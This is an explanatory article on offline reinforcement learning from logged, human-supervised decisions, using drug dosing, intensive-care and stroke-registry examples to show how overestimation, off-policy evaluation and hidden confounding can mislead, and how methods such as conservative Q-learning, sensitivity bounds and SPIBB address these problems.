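# Offline reinforcement learning in dialogue systems, clinical trials and crop management: why logged human-supervised data matters for safety

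## Learning from past decisions instead of live trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score, and gradually adjusts its behavior to increase its total score. It usually learns by trial and error, which does little harm in a board game but can hurt a hospital patient or a person in a conversation, or ruin a farmer's only maize crop of the year. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns a new way of making decisions from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes, usually decisions that people made, with no new interaction during training.

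Learning from past records puts nobody at further risk. But the records only show what happened after the decisions people made, and a system that improves on those decisions has to make some different ones. Most of the technical work in the field, and most of the danger, comes from having to estimate the results of decisions that the records don't show.

### A doctor adjusting a dose

A doctor might set a patient's dose of a blood-thinning drug every morning for ten days. The patient may form a clot if the dose is too low or bleed if it is too high. Researchers model this problem as a Markov decision process. The *state* is what the records show about the patient that morning, such as test results, age and recent doses. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is a number for the day, say 1 if the clotting test is in the target range, 0 if it is not, and −20 for a serious bleed. The *return*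 is the sum of the rewards, often with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that shrinks later rewards. Without the discount, a patient who spends seven days in range and never bleeds has a return of 7, while one who spends nine days in range and has a serious bleed on the tenth has a return of −11.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible action. The doctor's habits amount to a policy, even if nobody ever wrote it down. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from that morning on if a given policy makes all the remaining decisions. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same forecast for a state s and one particular action a: give this dose today, then follow the policy. Today's Q-value depends on tomorrow's:

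$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here r is today's reward, s′ is tomorrow's state, a′ is the dose the policy gives then, and 𝔼 is the average over the ways the patient might respond. The recursion lets a program learn from single days instead of whole hospital stays. Q-learning, the best-known family of algorithms, replaces a′ with the dose that has the highest Q-value, so the program estimates the value of acting as well as possible.

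The Markov assumption is that tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and action, so if yesterday's dose is still in the blood, the state has to include it. How the state is defined can change which treatments are recommended. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) grouped the measurements of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into 100 clusters and used each cluster as a state. When they repeated the procedure on the same data with different random starting points for the clustering, the recommended treatments matched those of the first run only 26 per cent of the time.

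### Online and offline

In online learning, the program would choose the ward's doses itself, adjusting after each result, and it would have to try some doses it knew little about. In offline learning, it must produce a finished policy without trying any doses, using only a log collected under a *logging policy* (here the habits of the ward's doctors). *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) also describes a middle setting, off-policy learning, in which the program reuses old experience but keeps gathering new experience. Many standard algorithms come from off-policy learning and implicitly depend on the new experience to correct their mistakes.

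On a hospital ward, a bad exploratory action harms the patient. In the widely used tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that live learning on patients may be too dangerous to attempt and that treating them with a partially trained policy is out of the question. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* makes the same argument but allows an exception for formal trials.

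A single bad reply in a conversation usually does less harm, though it can mislead or upset someone, and nobody can undo it to test a different reply on the same person. The larger obstacle is that training takes a great many conversations, each with a live human, which Levine and colleagues warn may be prohibitively expensive. Organisations that employ human agents can instead record the conversations those agents already have.

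A maize field gives one result a year. If a program withholds nitrogen in early summer to test the effect, the farmer has already lost part of the year's income by the time the harvest shows the result. Even then, the result is an unclear guide to the next season, because the weather will be different.

### How a rare action comes to look good

A learned policy is useful only if it sometimes departs from what the doctors did, so offline learning has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. The log supports some of these estimates far better than others, depending on its *coverage*, which is the extent to which it contains the actions a new policy would take in the situations where it would take them.

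Suppose that for patients in a certain state, the log has records of 400 mornings on the usual dose and two on a triple dose. Patients on the usual dose had an average return of 6. The triple dose is worse, with a true average of 2, but the two patients who received it each happened to have a return of 8. The program estimates 8 for the triple dose and 6 for the usual one, so it picks the triple dose.

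The error then spreads to other states, because Q-learning estimates the next day's value from whichever action looks best. Every state that tends to lead to this one now looks better too, and the program starts to favour doses that steer patients towards it. If the program were learning online, the next few patients given a triple dose would bleed and the estimate would fall. Nobody receives the triple dose during offline training, so no outcome corrects the estimate of 8.

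When a program searches many rarely tried doses for the best one, it is almost certain to find some that did well by luck. If a rare dose truly works half the time and the log holds two tries, both succeed one time in four. With ten such doses in the log, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 94 per cent, and the program favours doses with perfect records. Neural networks add a second source of error. A network estimates a value for any dose, including doses that no doctor ever gave, and for those the log has no outcomes to correct the estimate. Levine and colleagues point out that if the network wrongly gives an unfamiliar action a high value, training pushes the policy towards that action.

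More data of the same kind does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot. The policy's real performance rose and then dropped sharply as training went on, and larger logs did not generally prevent the drop.

This failure also occurs with real medical records. Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to their sepsis data and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The data therefore linked aggressive treatment with death but contained almost no evidence about minimal treatment, which the algorithm rated higher.

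### Three ways of staying near the records

*Behavioural cloning* trains a model by supervised learning to imitate the recorded decisions. It does not estimate Q-values, so it cannot overestimate them. However, the model copies the doctors' mistakes along with their skill, and it is unsafe over long sequences because one mistake can take the patient into a condition that the log hardly contains, where another is more likely. Levine and colleagues show that if the model errs at a rate ε on familiar states, the bound on its total mistakes over H decisions grows with H²ε. The bound would grow only with Hε if an expert could also label the new states that the model reaches. For ten decisions and a 1 per cent error rate, those terms are 1 and 0.1. Prudencio and colleagues treat cloning as the baseline that offline reinforcement learning has to beat. They suggest it might do so by filtering good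 decisions from bad ones, and by combining good stretches from different records even if no single patient had good care from start to finish.

*Conservative Q-learning* keeps the values and makes them pessimistic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

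The first term is the average Q-value of the actions that the new policy tends to choose (μ), the second is the average for the recorded actions, and training reduces the difference. In the dosing example, the triple dose loses value as soon as the program begins to choose it more often, while the usual dose, which appears in 400 records, gains value. The number α sets the strength of this effect. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, and under assumptions about coverage, the estimated value of the policy is with high probability no higher than its true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for an individual action can still be too high. On many benchmark tasks, their method achieved two to five times the return of earlier ones, and on several sets of human-generated data it was the only method they tested that beat plain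 cloning.

*Implicit Q-learning* never asks about an unrecorded action at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the search for the best action with a lopsided average over the recorded ones. For each state they fit a value V(s) that minimises

$$\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary mean. As τ approaches 1 it gives the value of the best recorded action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a setting that balances use of the best observed actions against the noise in a finite log.

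In the dosing example, if 200 patients had a dose worth 6 and 200 had a dose worth 8, τ = 0.7 puts the state's value at 7.4, a little above the mean. If 400 had the dose worth 6 and only two had the dose that seems to be worth 8, the two lucky patients barely raise the value, to 6.02. A second step updates Q from the observed reward plus the value of the next state, which averages out chance good responses. The last step is a form of cloning that gives recorded decisions more weight the further their Q-value is above V(s).

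All these methods require a choice about how far the new policy may stray from the recorded actions, and that choice matters a great deal. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, tested this on nine simulated locomotion tasks, using a method that favours high Q-values but penalises distance from the recorded actions. The mean score was 66.6 with a relatively strong penalty, but fell to 41.9 with a weaker one and 19.3 when the penalty was weakened further. Too strong a penalty, however, rules out improvements that the log would have supported. In a simulator, researchers can find the right setting by running the policy. A hospital can't do that, so choosing the setting is a difficult problem in itself.

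Both algorithms also have a limit that no setting removes. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that they make a program guess less about actions missing from the log but cannot recover a causal relation that the log leaves undetermined. A program that is pessimistic about rare actions can still favor a common action that looks good for the wrong reasons.

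### Judging a policy that nobody has tried

Before anyone uses a new policy on patients, they will want an estimate of how well it would do. *Off-policy evaluation* is the attempt to get that estimate from the old records. One approach, *importance weighting*, looks for patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have acted, and counts those patients more heavily:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

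N is the number of patients and R is each patient's return. The weight w is the product of one fraction per decision. Each fraction is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded dose, divided by the doctor's probability of choosing it, called the *logging probability*. If the logging probabilities are right and the coverage is complete, the estimate is correct on average.

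Multiplying the daily ratios can leave very few records with any weight. Suppose the ward uses only two doses and the doctors chose each half the time, whatever the patient's state. The new policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same dose in the same state. The doctor's dose matches the policy's with probability 1/2 on any one morning, and on all ten mornings with probability 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024. A record that matches on all ten mornings has a weight of 1,024, and every other record has a weight of zero, because a single mismatch puts a zero into the product. Out of 10,240 patients, about ten have a nonzero weight. If one of those ten had bled on the last day instead of finishing with a return of 7, the estimated value of the policy would drop by 1.8.

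Gottesman and colleagues saw the same collapse in practice. Of 3,855 patients in their test data, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those 25 had unusually short stays, at 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with an average of 13. One version of the estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the patients whose care matched that policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for treatment.

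A less drastic policy is far easier to evaluate. If the new policy chooses its preferred dose 60 per cent of the time and the other dose 40 per cent, no record has a weight of zero and the largest possible weight is about 6. The 10,240 patients then have an effective sample size of about 6,900, meaning they provide roughly as much information as 6,900 equally weighted patients. This is one reason Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to what physicians already do.

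The example so far assumes that the logging probabilities are known, but for human decisions they almost never are. A doctor writes down the dose without the probability of having chosen it. Someone then has to estimate the probabilities from the same log, and small errors also multiply. If the true probability is 0.5 each morning and the estimate is 0.4, the weight of a matching ten-day record is about 9,500 instead of 1,024. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which concerns patients coming off heart-support machines, rejects importance weighting because the log contained expert decisions without probabilities, and the estimated probabilities would have been least accurate where the weights were already most unstable.

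*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids both the multiplication and the logging probabilities by training a model to predict the new policy's long-run return. For each recorded day, the training target is the reward that followed plus the model's current prediction for the next morning, assuming the new policy picks the dose from then on. Refitting the model repeatedly carries information about late outcomes back to early decisions. Once the predictions settle, the estimate is their average over the patients' first mornings. The predictions are unreliable where the new policy would give a dose that the log hardly contains. Kumar and colleagues, who use the same evaluation step inside their learning algorithm, set out to fix this weakness.

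Such guesses can be far too high. Gottesman and colleagues tried a related approach, using a learned model of how patients respond to treatment. The model estimated a score of 70 for the learned policy, although the physicians' policy scored about 30 and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50.

Importance weighting and fitted Q-evaluation fail in different ways, so it makes sense to run both. Zhao recommends using at least two families of estimator and reporting any disagreement between them as a finding. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on what the records contain. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* adds that a policy should abstain where the log has no supporting data and that every value estimate should come with its effective sample size, but notes that nobody has yet tested these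 rules in mechanical circulatory support.

Medical research relies heavily on such estimates. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Three included a prospective trial in humans, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone. Zhao likewise finds many policies but little evidence from actual use, and many acute-care papers draw on just one or two intensive-care databases.

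### What human supervision gives and what it costs

The logs are mostly human-supervised data, meaning records of decisions that a responsible person made or approved. This supervision limits the harm done while the data accumulates. Doctors make mistakes, but they do not give extreme doses just to see what happens, and the patients in the log would have received treatment whether or not anyone later trained a program on it. The doctors' decisions also give the program a policy to fall back on. If the evidence for a change is weak, the program can keep doing what the doctors did, an approach known as safe policy improvement. Gottesman and colleagues think a program could identify the best of the decisions that clinicians already make, though they do not expect it to find a wonderful treatment that no clinician ever tried. They compare ignoring the records to telling a doctor never to learn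 from colleagues.

The same carefulness also limits what can be learned from the records. Levine and colleagues observe that offline learning should work very well on a log of uniformly random actions, where even algorithms without special safeguards can succeed, because no action is rare. But no hospital would let anyone collect such a log. Competent people avoid actions they believe are bad, so their records contain little direct evidence that those actions are bad. Zhao warns that even millions of records may contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

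Logs also omit many of the reasons for human decisions. A doctor may lower a dose because the patient looks frail or because a relative mentioned a fall. If the log leaves out that fact and it also affects the patient's outcome, the data has hidden confounding, which can distort the apparent effect of even the most common dose.

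## A worked example: what a ward's records hide when reasons go unrecorded

Medical records usually lack logging probabilities, and how much this matters depends on why they are missing. An analyst can sometimes work them out from the records, but when this is impossible, an evaluation that looks sound can favour a policy that would kill people.

### Four ways to lack a logging policy

In the mildest case, the hospital recorded everything its doctors took into account, but not how likely they were to choose each treatment. An analyst can estimate these probabilities from the records by fitting a model to the doctors' choices. If 90 of 100 patients in the same recorded condition received a drug, the drug's logging probability for that condition is about 0.9.

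It is much worse if the doctors acted on something the hospital didn't store, because the data can't be used to correct for a missing input that affected both the decision and the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider such unrecorded inputs normal in medicine. Logs can also lose inputs when someone condenses them for release. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, mention a public Yahoo recommendation log that has six summary numbers per user instead of the original 1,193 features.

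Records also tend to mix many decision-makers. Suppose that one doctor treats 80 per cent of patients and another treats 20 per cent, and that a rota splits patients evenly between them regardless of condition. The analyst can pool the two and use 50 per cent for a single decision, but not for a ten-day stay with the same doctor. Multiplying 0.5 by itself ten times gives one patient in 1,024 treated every day, when the true figure is about one in 19, nearly all of them patients of the first doctor. The analyst can fix this by estimating each day's probability from the doctor's identity or from the patient's earlier treatments. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) develops a method for mixed logs that uses an estimated policy without importance weights. But if the sickest patients go to the senior doctor for reasons that the log omits, this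 becomes another case of missing inputs.

The last case is a rule that never varied. Suppose a ward always treats patients above some test score and never treats the rest. Knowing this logging policy exactly doesn't help the ward estimate how patients above the cut-off would have done without treatment, because the log contains no untreated patients above it to give extra weight to. The records do show how well the rule itself worked. To learn about the alternative, the ward needs new data or knowledge from elsewhere.

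### The ward

In this invented example, a ward has 1,000 patients, 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill. The doctors can see who is severely ill, but the log doesn't record it. They treat 90 per cent of the severely ill patients and 10 per cent of the mildly ill ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
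| Mild | 50 | 3 (6%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 183 (36.6%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |

The treatment lowers mortality in both severe and mild patients. But the log contains only the bottom row, in which treated patients die more than twice as often as untreated ones. A program that learns from this log stops treating people and predicts that 15 per cent will die. Without treatment, 35 per cent would actually die (300 of the severe patients and 50 of the mild ones). That is 92 more deaths per 1,000 patients than under the doctors, when 25.8 per cent died. If everyone received the treatment, 23 per cent would die.

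Severity is the hidden confounder here. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible, so there is usually one. The error can also go the other way. If doctors give a drug only to patients who will benefit, it can look good for everybody.

Importance weighting with the true logging probabilities gives the right answers. To estimate mortality if everyone is treated, divide each death among the treated by the probability that the doctors would treat that patient. To estimate it if nobody is treated, do the same for the untreated:

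$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{180}{0.9}+\frac{3}{0.1}\right)=23\%,\qquad \frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{30}{0.1}+\frac{45}{0.9}\right)=35\%$$

The three mild patients who died under treatment count ten times each, since the doctors treated only one mild patient in ten. This weight depends only on a patient's chance of being treated, so if the doctors had written that chance, 0.9 or 0.1, beside each name, the log would not have needed a severity column.

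Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this. A log can safely merge different kinds of patient if each action has the same importance weight for all of them. For a policy of treating everyone, the weight of treatment is 1.11 for the severe patients and 10 for the mild ones, so the policy's effect can't be worked out from a log that merges them. Had the doctors treated half of each group, both weights would be 2 and merging the groups would be safe. Lee and colleagues also give a method for adding a few categories back to a condensed log. On 24 tasks built from KuaiRec, a recommendation dataset, adding up to 64 categories per record cut the remaining uncertainty by a median of 93 per cent. But constructing those categories requires the full histories.

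### When estimated probabilities beat the true ones

An analyst who has only the ward's log will try to estimate the logging probabilities from it. Because 500 of the 1,000 patients received treatment, the estimate is 0.5 for everyone. This describes the log accurately, but it gives every patient a weight of 2 and reproduces the misleading figures of 36.6 and 15 per cent.

If the log does include every input, estimating the probabilities works well and can even work better than using the true ones. Suppose the ward had logged severity, and by chance the doctors treated 60 of the 500 mild patients instead of the expected 50. The true probability is 0.1, so each of the 60 gets a weight of 10, and together they stand for 600 mild patients instead of 500. The estimated probability is 60/500, or 0.12, which corrects for the chance excess by giving each a weight of 8.33, so that together they stand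 for exactly 500.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, tested this on small grid worlds, a simulated moving point and two simulated robots. Probabilities estimated from the same records used for the evaluation often gave a lower average squared error than the true ones, although for one of the robots the difference was not statistically significant. In the grid world and the moving-point task, probabilities estimated from separate records did worse than the true ones, because they could not correct for chance variation in the records used for the evaluation.

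The theory behind this result requires a model that can represent the doctors' real policy, which it can't do if an input is missing, and the advantage is proven only for large samples. Hanna and colleagues warn that a very flexible model may overfit. Estimation errors also multiply over long sequences, and *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

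### Methods that never use the probabilities

Using a method without logging probabilities, such as fitted Q-evaluation, does not solve the problem on the ward. With severity missing from the records, fitted Q-evaluation can at best predict 36.6 per cent mortality with treatment and 15 per cent without it. Off-policy evaluation methods that use logging probabilities give exactly the same wrong estimates. Zhao makes the related point that calling a problem a Markov decision process does not prove that anyone has dealt with the confounding.

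Conservative Q-learning mainly lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the log, but here each action has 500 records. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that values learned this way are not robust to hidden confounders, and that adding good-quality offline data does not help.

Even imitating the ward's doctors fails. A behavioural clone learns to treat half of the patients, as the doctors do, but it cannot select the same half because the doctors' reasons were not recorded. Mortality is 29 per cent under the clone, against 25.8 per cent under the doctors.

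Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the same effect in the video game Pong. Their expert player tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. They hid the opponent's position from the learning program, so centre shots in the recordings appeared to win points by themselves. Standard deep Q-learning trained on these recordings never found an effective way to play, and did worse than a program that learned without recordings, by playing the game with the opponent's position hidden.

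### Two wards with the same log

A bigger log would not expose the mistake. A second ward could have an identical log even if its patients were all alike, its doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, and the treatment was harmful, with 36.6 per cent of treated patients dying and 15 per cent of untreated ones. The program would be right to stop treating patients on that ward, but the same decision would be disastrous on the first. A million more patients would only make the estimates of the two death rates more precise.

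Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, build an algorithm on this observation. They train several models to reproduce the recorded data, each with its own invented hidden variable, and use each model to estimate the value of an action. Hidden confounding probably makes little difference where the estimates agree. The algorithm therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the estimates, in addition to the usual pessimism of conservative Q-learning. They call this disagreement between models *delphic uncertainty*. In a simulation of sepsis, it did not shrink with more data, and it grew as the hidden variable had more influence on the doctors.

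Pace and colleagues also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, from which they deliberately removed variables such as age, weight and diagnosis. With nothing removed, conservative Q-learning scored 68.2, cloning 65.4 and the new method 67.6, a difference from conservative Q-learning within the margin of error. With all 14 variables removed, the new method scored 62.2, against 59.3 for conservative Q-learning and 59.6 for cloning, so removing the variables had eliminated conservative Q-learning's advantage over cloning. The test is informative but limited, because the researchers could correct the scores for the variables they had hidden but not for anything the hospital had never recorded.

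### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

Although the log can't reveal the hidden factor, an analyst can work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, adapted it to learning a policy. They assume that the true odds of treatment differ from the estimated odds by a factor of at most Γ:

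$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e/(1-e)}{\hat e/(1-\hat e)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

Here ê is the probability of treatment estimated from the log, and e is the true probability, which also accounts for what the log omits. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For any larger value, a treated patient's weight 1/e can be anywhere between 1 + (1/ê − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/ê − 1). The same formula applies to untreated patients, with 1 − ê and 1 − e in place of ê and e.

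On the ward ê is 0.5, so with Γ = 2 each weight lies between 1.5 and 3. Mortality under treatment is highest when the 183 treated patients who died each have a weight of 3 and the 317 who survived each have a weight of 1.5. The deaths then make up 549 of a total weight of 1,024.5, or 53.6 per cent. Swapping the weights gives the lowest possible figure, 22.4 per cent.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* that these ranges are wider than the assumption requires. In the calculation that gives 22.4 per cent, for example, the weights add up to about 1,226, although the ward has only 1,000 patients. Hess and colleagues derive the tightest range the assumption allows, known as a sharp bound. The table shows the results of both approaches for the ward.

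| Γ | Nobody treated, Kallus and Zhou | Everyone treated, Kallus and Zhou | Nobody treated, sharp | Everyone treated, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 36.6% | 15% | 36.6% |
| 1.5 | 10.5–20.9% | 27.8–46.4% | 12.5–18.8% | 30.5–45.8% |
| 2 | 8.1–26.1% | 22.4–53.6% | 11.3–22.5% | 27.5–52.5% |
| 9 | 1.9–61.4% | 6.0–83.9% | 8.3–52.8% | 20.3–64.8% |

At Γ = 1.5 the treated patients look worse off whatever the hidden factor is. With Kallus and Zhou's formula, the two ranges begin to overlap at about Γ = 1.8, so at Γ = 2 the log is no longer enough to tell whether treatment helps or harms. With the sharp bound, they begin to overlap at Γ = 2.44. The true value of Γ is 9, because a severe patient's odds of treatment were nine to one and the estimated odds were even. At Γ = 9 the ranges contain the true values of 35 and 23 per cent, but they are far too wide to guide a decision.

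*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of reading such results, which is to trust the estimate if the range is narrow and collect more informative data if it is wide. That works only if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding. An analyst on the ward who set Γ to 1.5 would get two narrow, well-separated ranges and approve the harmful policy. At Γ = 2, the sharp bound still favours stopping treatment and the older formula no longer does, even though the sharp bound is the better statistical method.

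Choosing Γ is therefore the hard part, and it can't be done from the data alone. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who make the decisions. Kallus and Zhou suggest asking whether the hidden factor would affect treatment as much as a recorded one, such as age or sex. Such comparisons can give large numbers. In the intensive-care records of Pace and colleagues, the probability of treatment for two otherwise similar patients differed by a factor of up to 48 when age was the hidden variable and up to 8.3 when it was weight. On the ward that factor is 9. These maximums may come from a few unusual situations, but they make Γ = 1.5 look optimistic. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) refines the search for a policy with the best worst case, but its method also needs somebody to supply Γ.

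### Cautious compared with what?

Even with no limit on Γ, the analyst can put an upper bound on the death rate. Half the patients received treatment, and 36.6 per cent of them died. At worst, all the others would also have died under treatment, so treating everyone would give a death rate of 68.3 per cent. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 57.5 per cent for treating nobody. Li and colleagues use a bound of this type at every step of their algorithm. Whenever the logged action differs from the one being evaluated, they assume the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. For an action that never appears in a state, as under a fixed rule, the bound is the worst case. On twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden, their algorithm consistently beat standard deep Q-learning.

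On the ward, however, a program that picks the policy with the lowest worst-case death rate would choose 57.5 per cent over 68.3 and stop treating people. The actual death rate would then be 35 per cent, which is within the guaranteed limit of 57.5 but higher than under the doctors. Assuming the worst about everything therefore does not ensure that the program does as well as the doctors already do.

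Kallus and Zhou instead compare each policy with a baseline, usually the current standard of care, and choose the policy whose worst-case result relative to that baseline is best. They prove that if Γ is large enough, the chosen policy is, with high probability, no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the log grows. The choice of baseline matters. If the ward's baseline is to treat everyone, then at Γ = 2 stopping could be up to 3.7 percentage points worse, so the program keeps treating. If the baseline is to treat nobody, the program never starts treating, whatever Γ is. The doctors' own policy can't be the baseline in this scheme, because it depends on severity, which the log doesn't record.

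Kallus and Zhou tested their method with data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50 per cent less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the therapy raised the risk so much that the researchers stopped that arm early. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on partly simulated data based on the observational study and checked them against the trial. Standard methods learned policies that did harm, while their method could improve on the baseline.

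### From one decision to many

The ward's doctors make one decision per patient, but when decisions are repeated, weak confounding quickly becomes strong. Suppose a hidden trait alone determines whether a patient recovers, half the patients have it, and the treatment does nothing. Each day, doctors treat patients who have the trait with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Of the patients treated on the first day, 60 per cent recover. Of those treated on all of the first ten days, 98 per cent recover, because a patient with the trait is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to be treated every day as a patient without it. Of those never treated in that time, 2 per cent recover. Namkoong and colleagues use a similar example to show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, however much data there is.

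Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affected only one known decision. In sepsis, that might be whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when doctors know things about the patient that never reach the record. Afterwards, the team is assumed to follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation, they compared a policy that always gives antibiotics at the start with one that doesn't. Their bounds distinguished the two policies up to Γ = 5.6, while a cruder bound failed at 1.75. They define Γ by comparing two patients with identical records, so their values are higher than Kallus and Zhou's, and the ward's factor is 81 on their scale. The simulator was also built to satisfy the one-decision assumption, but on a real ward a doctor might notice something unrecorded on any morning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that when hidden factors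 can affect every decision, the bounds stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5.

Another approach allows confounding at every step but limits how it carries over from one step to the next. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the odds limit to each decision in a process with no fixed end. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, assume that today's hidden factor depends on the past only through today's recorded state. A doctor's passing distraction would satisfy this assumption, but a patient's poverty or medical history would not, because it persists from day to day whatever the measurements are.

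This assumption is partly testable. Under some technical conditions, if a hidden factor persists, older records help to predict tomorrow's state even when the analyst already knows today's. If they do, the analyst can add earlier days to the state and try again. If the main worry is a factor that never changes, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against relying on their method and recommend measuring more about the patients. Their example is a model of diabetes treatment whose state consists only of a blood-sugar measure. It omits kidney function, which a hospital can record and which affects both the choice of drug and the course of the disease.

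### The stroke registry

Confounding is hard to observe directly in a real log because nobody knows the right answer. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, came close to doing so with a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted from 2018 on. The actions were six combinations of drugs, mostly to prevent clots, and the reward was based on the patient's disability three months later.

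Importance weighting was unusable because the effective sample size was only 0.21 per cent of the patients, or about 94 people. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned policy a small advantage over the doctors of +0.0069, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours, the advantage rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The effect was still small, about 6 per cent of one point on the seven-level disability scale, but it looked reliable.

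It also passed a common form of sensitivity analysis, with an *E-value* of about 18. The E-value is how strongly a hidden factor would need to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The 18 is less reassuring than it seems because Rhee calculated it from the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so a tiny effect can have a high E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

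Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from their condition on admission, without treatment data. The model explained 70 per cent of the variation. When Rhee used the difference between actual and predicted disability as the reward, and corrected the early-worsening penalty in the same way, the advantage fell to +0.0025, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.291). With disability after one year as the outcome, the advantage fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat strokes for any of the treatments compared.

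Unlike the invented ward, the registry recorded severity. According to Rhee, severity biased the evaluation through the reward, because disability after a stroke mostly reflects how bad the stroke was, and the evaluation counted this as an effect of treatment. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*. In principle, though, correcting for baseline condition should not have changed how the policies compared. A patient's condition on admission is the same whichever drug follows, so subtracting a number that depends only on that condition shifts the value of every policy equally. If the advantage disappears anyway, the most likely reason is that the fitted model did not properly adjust for severity, even though severity was among its inputs. Storing the inputs makes a correct evaluation possible, but the analyst still has to check that the model uses them correctly.

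The result doesn't show that the doctors' choices were the best possible. Rhee estimates that the correction may have removed up to 27 per cent of any real benefit. The hospitals were also large specialist centres that already followed the guidelines closely, so a learned policy had little to improve.

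## Falling back on an estimated human policy: the SPIBB algorithms

SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) is the best-known algorithm for safe policy improvement, in which a program departs from the doctors' decisions only where the records support a change. The "baseline" is the logging policy, and "bootstrapping" here means falling back on it.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). They were thinking partly of clinical tests and crop management, where the result of a decision can take years to appear and a bad policy could stay in use all that time. SPIBB needs the logging policy as an input. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020) that this input is often missing in dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests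 and crop management, because people supervise the data collection and nobody has a record of the policy they followed. They therefore estimate the policy from the same log.

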